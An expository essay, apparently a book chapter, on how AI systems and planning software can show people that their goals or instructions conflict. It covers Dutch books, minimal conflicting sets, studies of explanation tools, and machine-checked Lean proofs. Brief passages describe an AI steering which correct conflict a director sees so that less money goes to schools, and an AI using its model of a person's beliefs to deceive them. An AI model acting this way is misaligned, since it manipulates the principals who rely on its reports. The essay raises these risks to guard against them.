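Instructions can also contain estimates. In three separate emails, the director might tell the AI to assume a 50% chance that government funding for charities will rise next year, a 40% chance that it will stay the same and a 30% chance that it will fall. Exactly one of these must happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

Bets can demonstrate this conflict. Suppose there are three tickets, one for each outcome, that pay $1 if the outcome occurs. By the director's estimates, the fair prices are $0.50, $0.40 and $0.30. Someone who buys all three at those prices pays $1.20 and gets back $1.00, whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. If the prices had added up to less than $1, selling all three tickets would have guaranteed the loss instead.

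Other incoherent estimates are harder to spot. Suppose the director thinks the next grant application has a 60% chance of coming from the North, a 50% chance of coming from a school, and a 5% chance of coming from a school in the North. Someone who accepts these estimates as prices can be made to lose money by buying the first two tickets and selling the third, at a net cost of 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.05 = $1.05.

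| Next application | Payout from the two tickets bought | Payment on the ticket sold | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School in the North | $2 | $1 | −$0.05 |
| Other charity in the North | $1 | $0 | −$0.05 |
| School elsewhere | $1 | $0 | −$0.05 |
| Other charity elsewhere | $0 | $0 | −$1.05 |

It takes some thought to find these bets, but checking them takes four subtractions.

A finite list of prices is *coherent* if some assignment of probabilities to the possible cases makes every bet fair at its price. Some combination of the bets guarantees a loss exactly when the prices are incoherent, so every incoherent list has a witness of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that coherent prices never allow such a loss.

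The theorem is an example of *linear duality*, in which exactly one of two related systems of linear conditions has a solution. Write g(c, b) for what the buyer of bet b gains in case c, after subtracting the price. The two systems are:

- **Coherence:** there are probabilities p(c), none negative and adding up to 1, such that for every bet b the sum of p(c) × g(c, b) over all cases is zero.
- **Sure loss:** there are quantities x(b), positive for buying and negative for selling, such that for every case c the sum of x(b) × g(c, b) over all bets is below zero.

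If some set of probabilities makes each bet average zero, no combination of the bets can lose in every case. Any combination would also average zero under those probabilities, but one that loses in every case averages a loss under any probabilities.

We can see why one of them must have a solution by treating each case as a point whose coordinates are the gains on the different bets. For the three funding tickets, the points are (0.5, −0.4, −0.3), (−0.5, 0.6, −0.3) and (−0.5, −0.4, 0.7). The weighted averages of these points form a triangle. If the triangle contained the point (0, 0, 0), the weights that produced it would be coherent probabilities. But the coordinates of each point add up to −0.2, so the triangle lies in the plane x + y + z = −0.2, which does not pass through (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate has a coefficient of 1 in that equation, and these coefficients are the quantities to buy,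 one ticket of each kind.

The same holds for any finite number of cases and bets. Either the averages include zero, or a flat surface separates the averages from zero and gives the losing bets. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) attributes this geometric idea to de Finetti. *Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, under which prices are also incoherent if some combination of bets can win but can never lose, as when someone gives away a ticket on a possible event. The book also describes an algorithm that finds the refuting bets whenever the prices are incoherent, so a computer can do the search and the principal can check the result in a short table.

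Duality also explains why a simple sum was enough for the foundation. When linear conditions such as minimum shares of a budget conflict, you can always multiply each condition by some number and add the results to get a false statement. For the foundation, every multiplier is 1 and the false statement is that 105 is no more than 100. This guarantee holds for quantities that can take any value, but not for wishes about whole numbers or yes-or-no choices. Most computer scientists believe that some conflicts of those kinds have no short proof.

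The loss matters mainly as a sign that the director values the same thing in two ways. The three funding tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the director's estimates of their values add up to $1.20. This conflict exists even if nobody ever sells a ticket. As with the money pump, a person can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet, the person would be guaranteed a profit.

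Anyone who is less than certain of a mathematical truth can be led into bets on it that they are sure to lose. An AI shouldn't hold this against its principal, because it may be sensible to be unsure about a theorem one can't prove.

### Two rules that collide in one case

Some rules conflict only in particular circumstances. The director may have told the AI to decide every emergency request within 48 hours and to get the treasurer's signature on any grant above $10,000. The treasurer signs only on Fridays. The AI can follow both rules for years without a conflict. The witness is an emergency request for $15,000 that arrives on a Saturday morning. The director can check that both rules apply to it and that no decision can satisfy both, and can also judge whether such a request is likely.

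AI companies have the same problem with their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts in these documents. They started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had language models write requests that set two of them against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting claiming that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

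Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then had three language models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published Model Spec. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. The judges found that all five answers broke the rules in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. Some of these cases involved requests for information that could be dangerous but also had legitimate research uses. Answering risked breaking the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

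This is a good way to find places worth examining, but it doesn't prove the rules conflict. A sixth answer might have satisfied both rules, for example by giving only the harmless part of the information. The judges also disagreed about 23 to 32% of the time, depending on the pair. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) add in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that models may disagree because of their training, and that a real conflict can go unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way.

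Xie and colleagues split the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and asked Claude Opus 5 to look for conflicts within each group. To report a conflict, Claude had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that the surrounding text didn't resolve the conflict. Two human reviewers then examined each report.

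| What Claude had to provide | Conflicts reported | Conflicts the reviewers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the conflict | 221 | 3 (1.4%) |
| A situation and both arguments | 13 | 5 (38.5%) |

The stricter requirement removed most of the false alarms and increased the number of real conflicts found. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the situation from that of the two arguments. The reviewers still rejected eight of the 13 reports, so a concrete situation doesn't guarantee that a conflict is real, and people need to check it.

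In one accepted case, a user gives the model code that contains a syntax error and asks it to add comments and return only the code. One rule forbids the model from changing anything the user didn't ask it to change, and another requires it to produce code that runs. In another case, a developer's program sends the model the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to translate. One rule requires the model to translate it without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

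These situations are specific enough for readers to disagree with the reviewers. The rule about code says that it should "typically" run, which arguably leaves room for an exception. In a third accepted case, a mother who has put her child at risk asks the model to say that she isn't a bad mother. One rule permits polite reassurance but doesn't require it, and the other forbids flattery. A model that offers no reassurance follows both rules, so they don't conflict by the definition used here. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and began discussing them internally.

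### A board whose votes form a cycle

A group can have a preference cycle even when none of its members does. Suppose the foundation's three trustees rank three programmes:

| Trustee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Schools | Clinics | Housing |
| 2 | Clinics | Housing | Schools |
| 3 | Housing | Schools | Clinics |

Schools beat clinics, clinics beat housing, and housing beats schools, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The table of rankings shows the conflict, and each trustee can check it by confirming their own row and counting the votes.

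The board has a conflict only if it treats each majority vote as a wish of the board. It could choose another voting method, so no trustee has to change their mind. Until it does, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the board first compares schools with clinics and then compares the winner with housing, housing wins. If it starts with clinics and housing, schools win, and if it starts with housing and schools, clinics win. An AI that prepares the board's agenda would also have this power, and the trustees might not notice without the table.

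### How many sets there are, and which one the AI shows

A minimal set needn't be small. If someone's stated preferences form a single cycle through fifty options, the minimal set contains all fifty preferences, because dropping any one of them would end the conflict. Each is easy to check, but few people would want to go through them all.

There can also be too many minimal conflicting sets for a principal to read. Suppose the director promises at least 10% of the budget to each of twenty programmes and bans double counting. Any ten of the promises can be met with exactly the whole budget, but any eleven conflict because they need 110%. This gives 167,960 minimal conflicting sets.

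Showing people the smallest conflicting set would help, but finding it can take a lot of computation. Fischetti (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs*, points out that the deletion procedure stops at the first minimal set it reaches, while other sets for the same problem may be much smaller. Finding the smallest is NP-hard even for linear conditions, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Fischetti tested a method on 30 problems from a 2027 international programming competition on this task, each with at most 1,000 removable parts. In about half the cases, it found a set and proved that no smaller one exists.

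His tests also revealed a false conflict. The competition's official checker had accepted a set as impossible to satisfy, but exact arithmetic showed that it could be satisfied. A mechanical check can therefore be wrong if it rounds its numbers.

For many practical problems, the first set found may be good enough. Lera-Leri and colleagues compared the sets a commercial solver found for scheduling and auction problems with the smallest possible sets. According to Fischetti, the smallest set had at least three fewer conditions in only 7% of cases, and finding it took about 10,000 times as long.

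The choice of set matters more when an AI has a reason to prefer one. In the foundation's list of thirteen instructions, the set the director sees depends on the order in which the AI tries removing instructions. If it starts with the schools quota, the quotas for the North and the other regions still conflict, so the director sees only those two. If it starts with the quota for the other regions, the director sees the four original wishes, including the schools quota. Both reports are correct and minimal. An AI that wanted less money to go to schools could therefore choose the second order every time, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it.

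A fixed order, such as oldest instruction first, would leave the AI less of this choice. Lera-Leri and colleagues also cite methods that select the set according to the user's own preferences. The director can test the AI's choice more directly by asking for a conflict that doesn't involve the schools quota. If the AI produces one, dropping that quota won't be enough to resolve every conflict. If it says there is none, it should be able to show a budget that meets every other wish, which the director can check line by line.

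## How planning software tells users that their goals conflict

Some planning software already shows minimal conflicting sets to people who have never heard of them. A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve certain goals. It might plan routes for delivery trucks or a day's tasks for a space mission. When time, fuel or money runs short, the planner can't meet every goal, and the user will want to know why.

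In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues describe a system that explains this to lay users in conversation. One of their examples is a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match both need the evening, so they conflict. The system works like this:

1. The user chooses the goals that the plan must meet. The planner returns a plan or reports that none exists.
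2. The user asks a question in ordinary words, such as "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model sorts it into one of six types and identifies the goal it concerns.
3. If the goal is new, the language model translates it into *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes □¬at(kid, store), where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The system can also translate the formula back into plain words.
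4. Planning algorithms compute the minimal conflicting sets and the correction sets. The language model plays no part in this.
5. The language model puts the result into words: "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The question types came from interviews at a manufacturing company with future users of such a planner. The table shows how the system's rules would answer each type for the foundation's thirteen instructions.

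| Situation | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No budget meets all the chosen wishes | Why is this impossible? | The North, schools, core costs and the ban on double counting conflict. So do the North and the other regions. |
| | How can I make it possible? | Drop the North, or drop the other regions and one of schools, core costs and the ban. |
| A budget meets every wish except the quota for the North | Why not the North? | It conflicts with the other regions, and with schools, core costs and the ban taken together. |
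| | What if I insist on it? | You can't keep the other regions, and you can't keep all three of schools, core costs and the ban. |
| | Can it be met? | Not without giving up something this budget meets. |
| | How can it be met? | Drop the other regions and one of schools, core costs and the ban. |

All of these answers are lists of goals. The system reports which goals conflict but leaves out the reasoning that shows why, such as the sum that comes to 105%. This hardly matters for dinner and a match, because the parent can supply the missing step, but it matters more when a conflict depends on driving times and the number of seats in a car.

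### The 2026 user study

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people recruited online. Each participant planned a day for a parent and two children, choosing from 19 activities worth one to three points each. Only the parent could drive. The activities had 224 minimal conflicting sets and 313 correction sets. The best selection scored 27 points and left out six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, which was worth the maximum three points. Participants had 15 minutes and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for a high score.

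Of the participants, 66 could type questions to the language model or click on questions that it suggested. The other 65 used a template interface, where they picked from the fixed question types and received every relevant conflict in standard wording. The researchers switched off the translation of new goals to give everyone the same problem, so the study didn't test the third step.

| | Language model | Templates |
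| --- | --- | --- |
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores between the language-model group and the template group was not significant. The language-model group asked half as many questions, but the model could turn one question into several queries, so an average of 11.4 questions produced 41.7 queries. This group gave significantly higher ratings for how much the explanations improved their plans and made the task easier, although their plans were hardly better. People in this group who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), a pattern that did not appear in the template group. More motivated people may simply have asked more questions and tried harder.

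The study had no group without explanations, because an earlier experiment had already found that explanations of this kind work better than none.

The researchers added suggested questions because lay users in a pilot had struggled to think of their own. Participants took 62% of their questions from these suggestions, so the model that writes them has a lot of influence over which conflicts people look into.

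The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand, and the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not check whether the model's answers matched the planner's results. Participants couldn't check this either, because the language-model interface didn't show them the planner's list of conflicts. The template interface, which people liked less, did show them the exact list.

### Earlier tools

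*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) tested a forerunner of this system on six planning researchers who already knew the method. They planned deliveries for two trucks with limited fuel, and only three of them could ask why a plan left out a goal. All three scored 9 points, in 6.3 rounds on average. Of the others, one gave up after five rounds, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points. Six people are too few to establish much, but their complaints revealed a limitation. Almost all of them began with a set of goals that no plan could meet, and the tool could only answer questions about an existing plan. The 2026 system can explain why no plan exists.

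Besides listing conflicting goals, software can explain an impossible request by identifying a necessary step that cannot be done. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, find this step by first simplifying the problem until it has a solution. Suppose a user wants one taxi for herself and three friends, but a new city rule limits taxis to two passengers. If the software ignores that rule, it can find trips that work. It then looks for steps that all such trips must include, such as having three passengers in the taxi. Finally, it puts the rule back and reports the first of these steps that the rule makes impossible.

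This gives the user a short argument that no trip will work, because every trip needs three passengers in the taxi at some point and the taxi may hold only two. A list of failed trips would prove much less, since a trip not on the list might succeed.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked online workers to read a dialogue about a delivery and choose the explanation they preferred. Of 39 people, 95% chose one of the shorter explanations over a list of three failed plans. In a second survey of 60 people, about three quarters preferred an explanation that named the impossible step to one that only showed how a single plan fails. Neither survey tested whether people understood the explanation or could spot a mistake in it.

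### When the user is missing a fact

The taxi passenger may reason well and still miss the conflict because she hasn't heard of the new rule. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) gives two reasons why users need explanations: their understanding of the task differs from the system's, and they can't work through every inference. If the user's understanding is wrong, a list of conflicting goals will only puzzle them, so the explanation has to supply the missing fact.

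In *model reconciliation*, software compares a robot's model of a task with a person's and searches for the smallest set of corrections that would make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may fall over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a waste of time. The only correction they need is that moving requires a tucked arm.

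In an example from *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), a fire chief wants to send out small engines and big engines, post on social media and address the press. The planning software's model contains two rules that the chief doesn't know: the two kinds of engine can't go out together, and a social media post rules out a separate address because the press will pick up the news from the post. The software looks for the smallest set of facts that makes the chief's proposal impossible, and it reports only the rule about the press.

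That fact is enough to reject the proposal, but the chief still doesn't know about the engines. The system can also list both conflicting pairs and prompt the chief to choose which action to keep. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that users may need further explanations to understand some pairs.

Stating the missing fact also lets the user dispute it. The chief might reply that journalists who have read a post can still attend a press conference, so the post would make the address unnecessary rather than impossible. If the system had reported only that the post and the address conflict, the chief would have had nothing to object to.

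The same could happen at the foundation if the director is counting on reserves to fund grants but its deed forbids that use. The AI then has to cite the relevant clause so that the director can read it.

To find the missing fact, the software needs to know what the user believes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the original method assumed the software had this knowledge, while a later version looks for explanations that work for several possible sets of beliefs. There may also be several equally small explanations that users don't value equally, so the system has some choice over what to tell people. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues also discusses how an AI could use its model of a person's beliefs to deceive them. An AI that can work out which true fact would change someone's mind can probably find a false claim that would do the same.

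### What a language model can lose in a paraphrase

A solver's result can be exact and still reach the user with errors. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026) measured some of these errors in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*. Their system answers questions about recommended plans, such as a student's course schedule for a six-semester degree.

Suppose the student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4. The system adds that request to the university's rules and requires the new schedule to be at least as good as the recommended one. If no schedule meets all these requirements, a solver finds a minimal set of rules that conflict. The system turns each rule in the set into a standard sentence and links rules that involve the same decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o then writes an explanation from the resulting network, which the researchers call a *graph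 of reasons*.

The student can check the main argument against the course catalogue. Two later courses require Programming Fundamentals, so neither can come before semester 5. Operating Systems Programming, which is compulsory, requires one of those two, so it can't come before semester 6. But semester 6 is in spring, and the course runs only in autumn.

The solver's set also included the rules that the two intermediate courses run only in spring, which this argument doesn't need, possibly because the solver splits each prerequisite into a separate condition for every semester. A set that is minimal for the solver can then contain more sentences than the reader needs.

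GPT-4o mentioned all eight rules when it had the graph. When it had only a list of the same rules, it mentioned three: students can take Programming Fundamentals only once, and it must come before each of the two intermediate courses. Those rules don't exclude semester 4, since the student could take both intermediate courses in semester 6. The explanation read well and its conclusion was true, but its reasons didn't support that conclusion.

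Across 130 questions about degrees and construction-style project schedules, the graph helped considerably.

| Share of the solver's reasons that GPT-4o mentioned | With the graph | With a plain list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree planning | 84% | 64% |
| Project scheduling | 85% | 69% |

With fewer than five reasons, GPT-4o could give a complete explanation from either. Even 84% is worse than it sounds, because if a paraphrase leaves out any member of a minimal set, a careful reader should conclude that the goals are compatible. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably leave out less. The score also doesn't account for anything false that the model might add. By a standard readability formula, the degree explanations required an estimated 21 years of education, with or without the graph, which is more than most people choosing undergraduate courses have.

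A paraphrase can also misstate which wishes conflict. The quotas for the North, schools and core costs can't all be met under the ban on double counting, but any two of them can. The paraphrase "the North and schools conflict" would therefore describe a conflict that doesn't exist. Fouilhé and colleagues explained this distinction in their instructions to the language model, but didn't measure how often the model followed it.

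A language model without a solver may invent a conflict just because the user's question assumes one. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked GPT-4o why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 3. Semester 3 would have been just as good as the recommended semester, but the model replied that moving the course there would break the prerequisites of other courses. The solver in their own system found no conflict, so that system would have told the student that semester 3 was fine.

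An interface could guard against some of these errors by showing the solver's own list below the language model's answer. The user could then check whether the model had left out a reason or added one.

### Whether the users checked anything

Most of these studies can't distinguish users who check an explanation from users who accept it without checking. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, someone who accepted every correct answer unchecked would have earned as many points as someone who checked each one, and would have had more time left to improve the plan. A high score is evidence that the explanations were useful, but not that users checked them.

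Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether 35 students would accept a system's plan for a delivery problem. They gave the students the rules but withheld two facts, so the plan appeared to break the rules. All but three students asked for an explanation, which suggests that most people won't simply accept a plan that looks wrong. Of those who received the missing facts one at a time, 83% accepted the plan, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. The students had chosen which kind of explanation to ask for, so the groups may have differed from the start. If people are more willing to accept true facts when they receive them one at a time, this may also apply to false facts.

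*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a test of verification. Participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot and had an outdated map of the building. They had to judge whether the robot's route was the best one or merely one that worked, and could ask for corrections to the map. The payment scheme discouraged wrong answers. According to Sreedharan and colleagues' book, most participants judged the routes correctly.

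These participants had to use the explanation to evaluate the plan, so agreeing with the robot every time wouldn't have been enough. But they had no way to check the corrections, such as a claim that rubble blocked a corridor. The experiment shows that people can reason from facts an AI gives them, but it didn't test whether they would notice a false one, because every correction was true.

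## Proofs checked by machine and explained step by step

The director can check the foundation's conflict with one sum, and the student can check the degree plan against a course catalogue. Other conflicts have proofs with thousands or millions of steps, which nobody will read. Software can still check such a proof, and can sometimes shorten it enough for a person to follow.

### Conflicts without a short proof

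Suppose the director wants eleven site visits in ten working days, with at most one visit a day. Counting shows at once that this is impossible. It is an example of the *pigeonhole principle*: if there are only ten holes, eleven pigeons can't each have their own.

Many solvers for yes-or-no problems can't count like this. They rely on *resolution*, a rule for combining two either-or statements. From "P or Q" and "not P, or R", it derives "Q or R". To apply it, a solver first turns the director's wishes into 561 statements. Eleven each state that one visit takes place on day 1, or day 2, and so on up to day 10. The other 550 each rule out one pair of visits on the same particular day. The proof is finished when resolution reaches a contradiction.

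In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Roughly speaking, each statement in such a proof is about particular visits on particular days. No short statement can express "any six visits need six days", so the proof has to cover a huge number of arrangements separately.

The same conflict has a short proof in other systems. A system that can add needs only the conditions that each of the 11 visits takes up at least one day and each of the 10 days has room for at most one visit. Adding up these 21 conditions gives the false statement that 11 is no more than 10, just as the foundation's quotas gave 105 and 100. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution also has fairly short proofs if it can introduce new variables as abbreviations. A long proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean the conflict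 is complicated, and an AI should try other systems before it gives a person a long proof.

Some proofs stay long in every system people have tried. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check it. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

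### Proof logging

When a solver reports that no schedule exists, the user has nothing to check unless the solver also supplies a proof. This matters because solvers make mistakes.

A *certifying algorithm* outputs each answer with evidence for it. Solvers do this through *proof logging*, which records each conclusion they reach while searching and the reasons for it. A *proof checker*, a small separate program, then tests every line of the log against fixed rules. The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

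Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, use a log format with two kinds of line. The first records a conclusion drawn from a single rule and the method used, so that the checker can repeat the step. The second combines conclusions from earlier lines. If every line passes and the last is a contradiction, the rules conflict. A line passes as long as it follows, even if the solver found it by luck or because of a bug.

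### What a principal still has to trust

Because the checker tests every line, the principal doesn't have to trust the AI that found the proof, even if that AI was trying to deceive them. They do have to trust three other things:

- the translation, because the formal wishes must mean what the principal meant;
- the statement, because the theorem must say that these wishes conflict, without any extra assumptions;
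- the checker, because the program, its rules of logic and the computer that runs it must all work.

A checker can't detect errors in the translation or the statement. Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Two lines of Lean appear to state this, but the Lean statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

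In mathematics, a successful proof is thus some evidence that the statement is right. Xena Project makes this point about the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that an AI system from the company Axiom proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the best evidence that they are correct is that the system proved the theorem.

A proof of a conflict gives no such reassurance, because recording a wish too strictly makes the conflict easier to prove. The director has one advantage over the mathematicians, since the foundation's statement is only four sentences and a budget limit. The AI should not be able to edit these afterwards. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about AI-written Lean proofs, recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and having a program compare the finished proofs with them.

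Claims about what a proof shows can be wrong even when the proof is sound. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of the 26 Lean files behind one website's mathematical claims. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

### What checking added to OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

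None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena Project notes, so no checker had tested the faulty step. This is weaker evidence for checking than it seems, because all three withdrawals came from one error and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code. Even if formal proofs were no more reliable than written ones, a single error would fall among those manuscripts more than half the time. The better reason to trust checked proofs is that a checker tests each step, so it rejects a step that fails because of a wrong sign, however plausible the surrounding text is.

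The Lean code also covered less than a reader might assume. Xena Project found that, for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena Project reported that nobody had yet checked this systematically, though it had no reason to expect the checks to fail.

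A correct formal proof doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can change the argument. The theorem stated in Lean is still proved, but the check is little evidence that the argument people read is correct.

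An AI could give the director a checked proof along with a fluent explanation that uses different reasoning, much as GPT-4o's explanation of the degree plan gave reasons that didn't support its conclusion. Building the explanation from the proof itself is safer.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most purposes. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The effort required is no longer a good reason to leave out a formal proof when the conflict is among a few dozen instructions.

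### Turning a solver's log into steps a person can follow

Bleukx and colleagues start from what they call an *abstract proof*, a list of steps, each with reasons and a conclusion. A step is valid if its conclusion follows from its reasons, and if every reason is either an original rule or the conclusion of an earlier step. If the last conclusion is a contradiction, the list proves that the rules conflict.

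Solver logs and explanations for people both fit this definition, but their steps differ. A log uses technical versions of the rules, and its conclusions can be long either-or statements. In an explanation, each step relies on the user's own rules and on facts already established, and its conclusion is a simple fact, such as "job A starts by hour 3".

Their method turns a log into an explanation as follows:

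1. Remove every line about an *auxiliary variable*, which the software introduced and the user has never heard of. Wherever a later line relied on the removed line, insert the removed line's reasons instead.
2. Replace each technical rule with the user's rule that it came from. The conclusions still follow, because the user's rule is at least as strong.
3. Delete lines that no later line uses.
4. Remove conclusions that involve more than one of the user's quantities, in the same way as in step 1.
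5. Merge steps that have identical reasons.

The software can also remove unnecessary reasons from each step. A conclusion follows from a set of reasons exactly when those reasons conflict with the conclusion's opposite, so the software can keep the opposite fixed and look for a minimal set of reasons that conflicts with it. It works backwards from the final contradiction and discards any step no longer needed. It can search only the reasons in the log, or it can search all the user's rules and earlier conclusions, which takes longer but can give simpler steps.

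Bleukx and colleagues illustrate this with four jobs on two machines. Each job must start at a whole hour from 0 to 6. The rules are:

- Jobs A (3 hours) and C (4 hours) both need machine 1, which does one job at a time.
- Jobs B (4 hours) and D (5 hours) both need machine 2, which also does one job at a time.
- A must finish before B starts.
- C must finish before D starts.

The solver in this example doesn't support a "one job at a time" constraint, so the software introduces an auxiliary variable for each machine. The one for machine 1 records whether A goes before C. The resulting log has 14 lines, with conclusions such as "A goes before C, or A starts at hour 4 or later, or C starts before hour 0". Removing the auxiliary variables and the longer statements leaves five steps, and removing unnecessary reasons leaves three.

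| Step | Reasons | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A must finish before B starts | A starts at hour 3 or earlier |
| 2 | Step 1, and machine 1 does one job at a time | C starts at hour 3 or later |
| 3 | Step 2, and C must finish before D starts | Contradiction |

The user can check each step in their head. B starts at hour 6 at the latest and A takes three hours, so A must start by hour 3. C takes four hours, so it can't finish before A starts and has to wait until A is done, at hour 3 or later. So C finishes at hour 7 at the earliest, which is too late for D to start. The five-step version used Machine 2's rule, but the final version doesn't need it.

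The table omits the latest starting hour, though the argument depends on it. The method doesn't list this limit as a reason because it treats it as part of each variable's definition. But a user might be willing to change it. If jobs could start as late as hour 7, A could start at hour 0, B and C at hour 3, and D at hour 7. An explanation should therefore list such limits alongside the rules.

### How short the explanations become

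Bleukx and colleagues tested their method on 100 scheduling problems with 25 tasks each, 100 Sudokus that contained a mistake, and 102 other small models with a deliberate error. They compared it with an earlier method that builds explanations from scratch. On the scheduling problems and Sudokus, the fastest version of their method was about 100 times faster. The slowest version was at least 10 times faster on all three types. The earlier method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 small models.

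The table gives the average number of steps in an explanation, followed by the average number of user rules in its largest step.

| Method | Scheduling | Sudoku | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New method, without removing unnecessary reasons | 24.3 steps, 2.7 rules | 85.9 steps, 7.5 rules | 11.5 steps, 3.5 rules |
| New method, choosing reasons from all the rules | 2.2 steps, 1.0 rule | 62.6 steps, 3.4 rules | 8.6 steps, 2.0 rules |
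| Earlier method | 2.1 steps, 1.0 rule | 37.2 steps, 1.2 rules | 7.3 steps, 1.4 rules |

The scheduling explanations are short enough for almost anyone to read. An explanation with 63 steps is a lot to read for someone who only wanted to know why a Sudoku has no solution, although the solver's logs for these puzzles were much longer, averaging about 470 conclusions. Bleukx and colleagues measured only the size of the explanations, not whether people could follow them.

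The number of rules in a step also doesn't always show how hard the step is to check. The eleven site visits need only one step and one rule, "no two visits on the same day". This step is easy for someone who thinks of counting the visits, which is easier to think of when the rule is in the user's words than when it is split into 550 statements about pairs of visits. But a single rule can cover dozens of tasks on one machine, and a person might need a long time to see why they don't fit. An AI could divide such a step into smaller ones when the user asks.

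Shortening a proof can also make it less clear. Auxiliary variables can stand for ideas that make an argument much shorter, as in Cook's proofs. Bleukx and colleagues remove them all because users don't know what they mean, but suggest that some might be useful in explanations. In the scheduling example, "A goes before C" is an ordinary idea that the software could put into words.

### Training models to write reasoning that people can check

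Software can rewrite a solver's log because every line has an exact meaning. Language models mostly explain themselves in ordinary prose, so researchers have tried training them to make that prose easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports doing this with grade-school maths problems.

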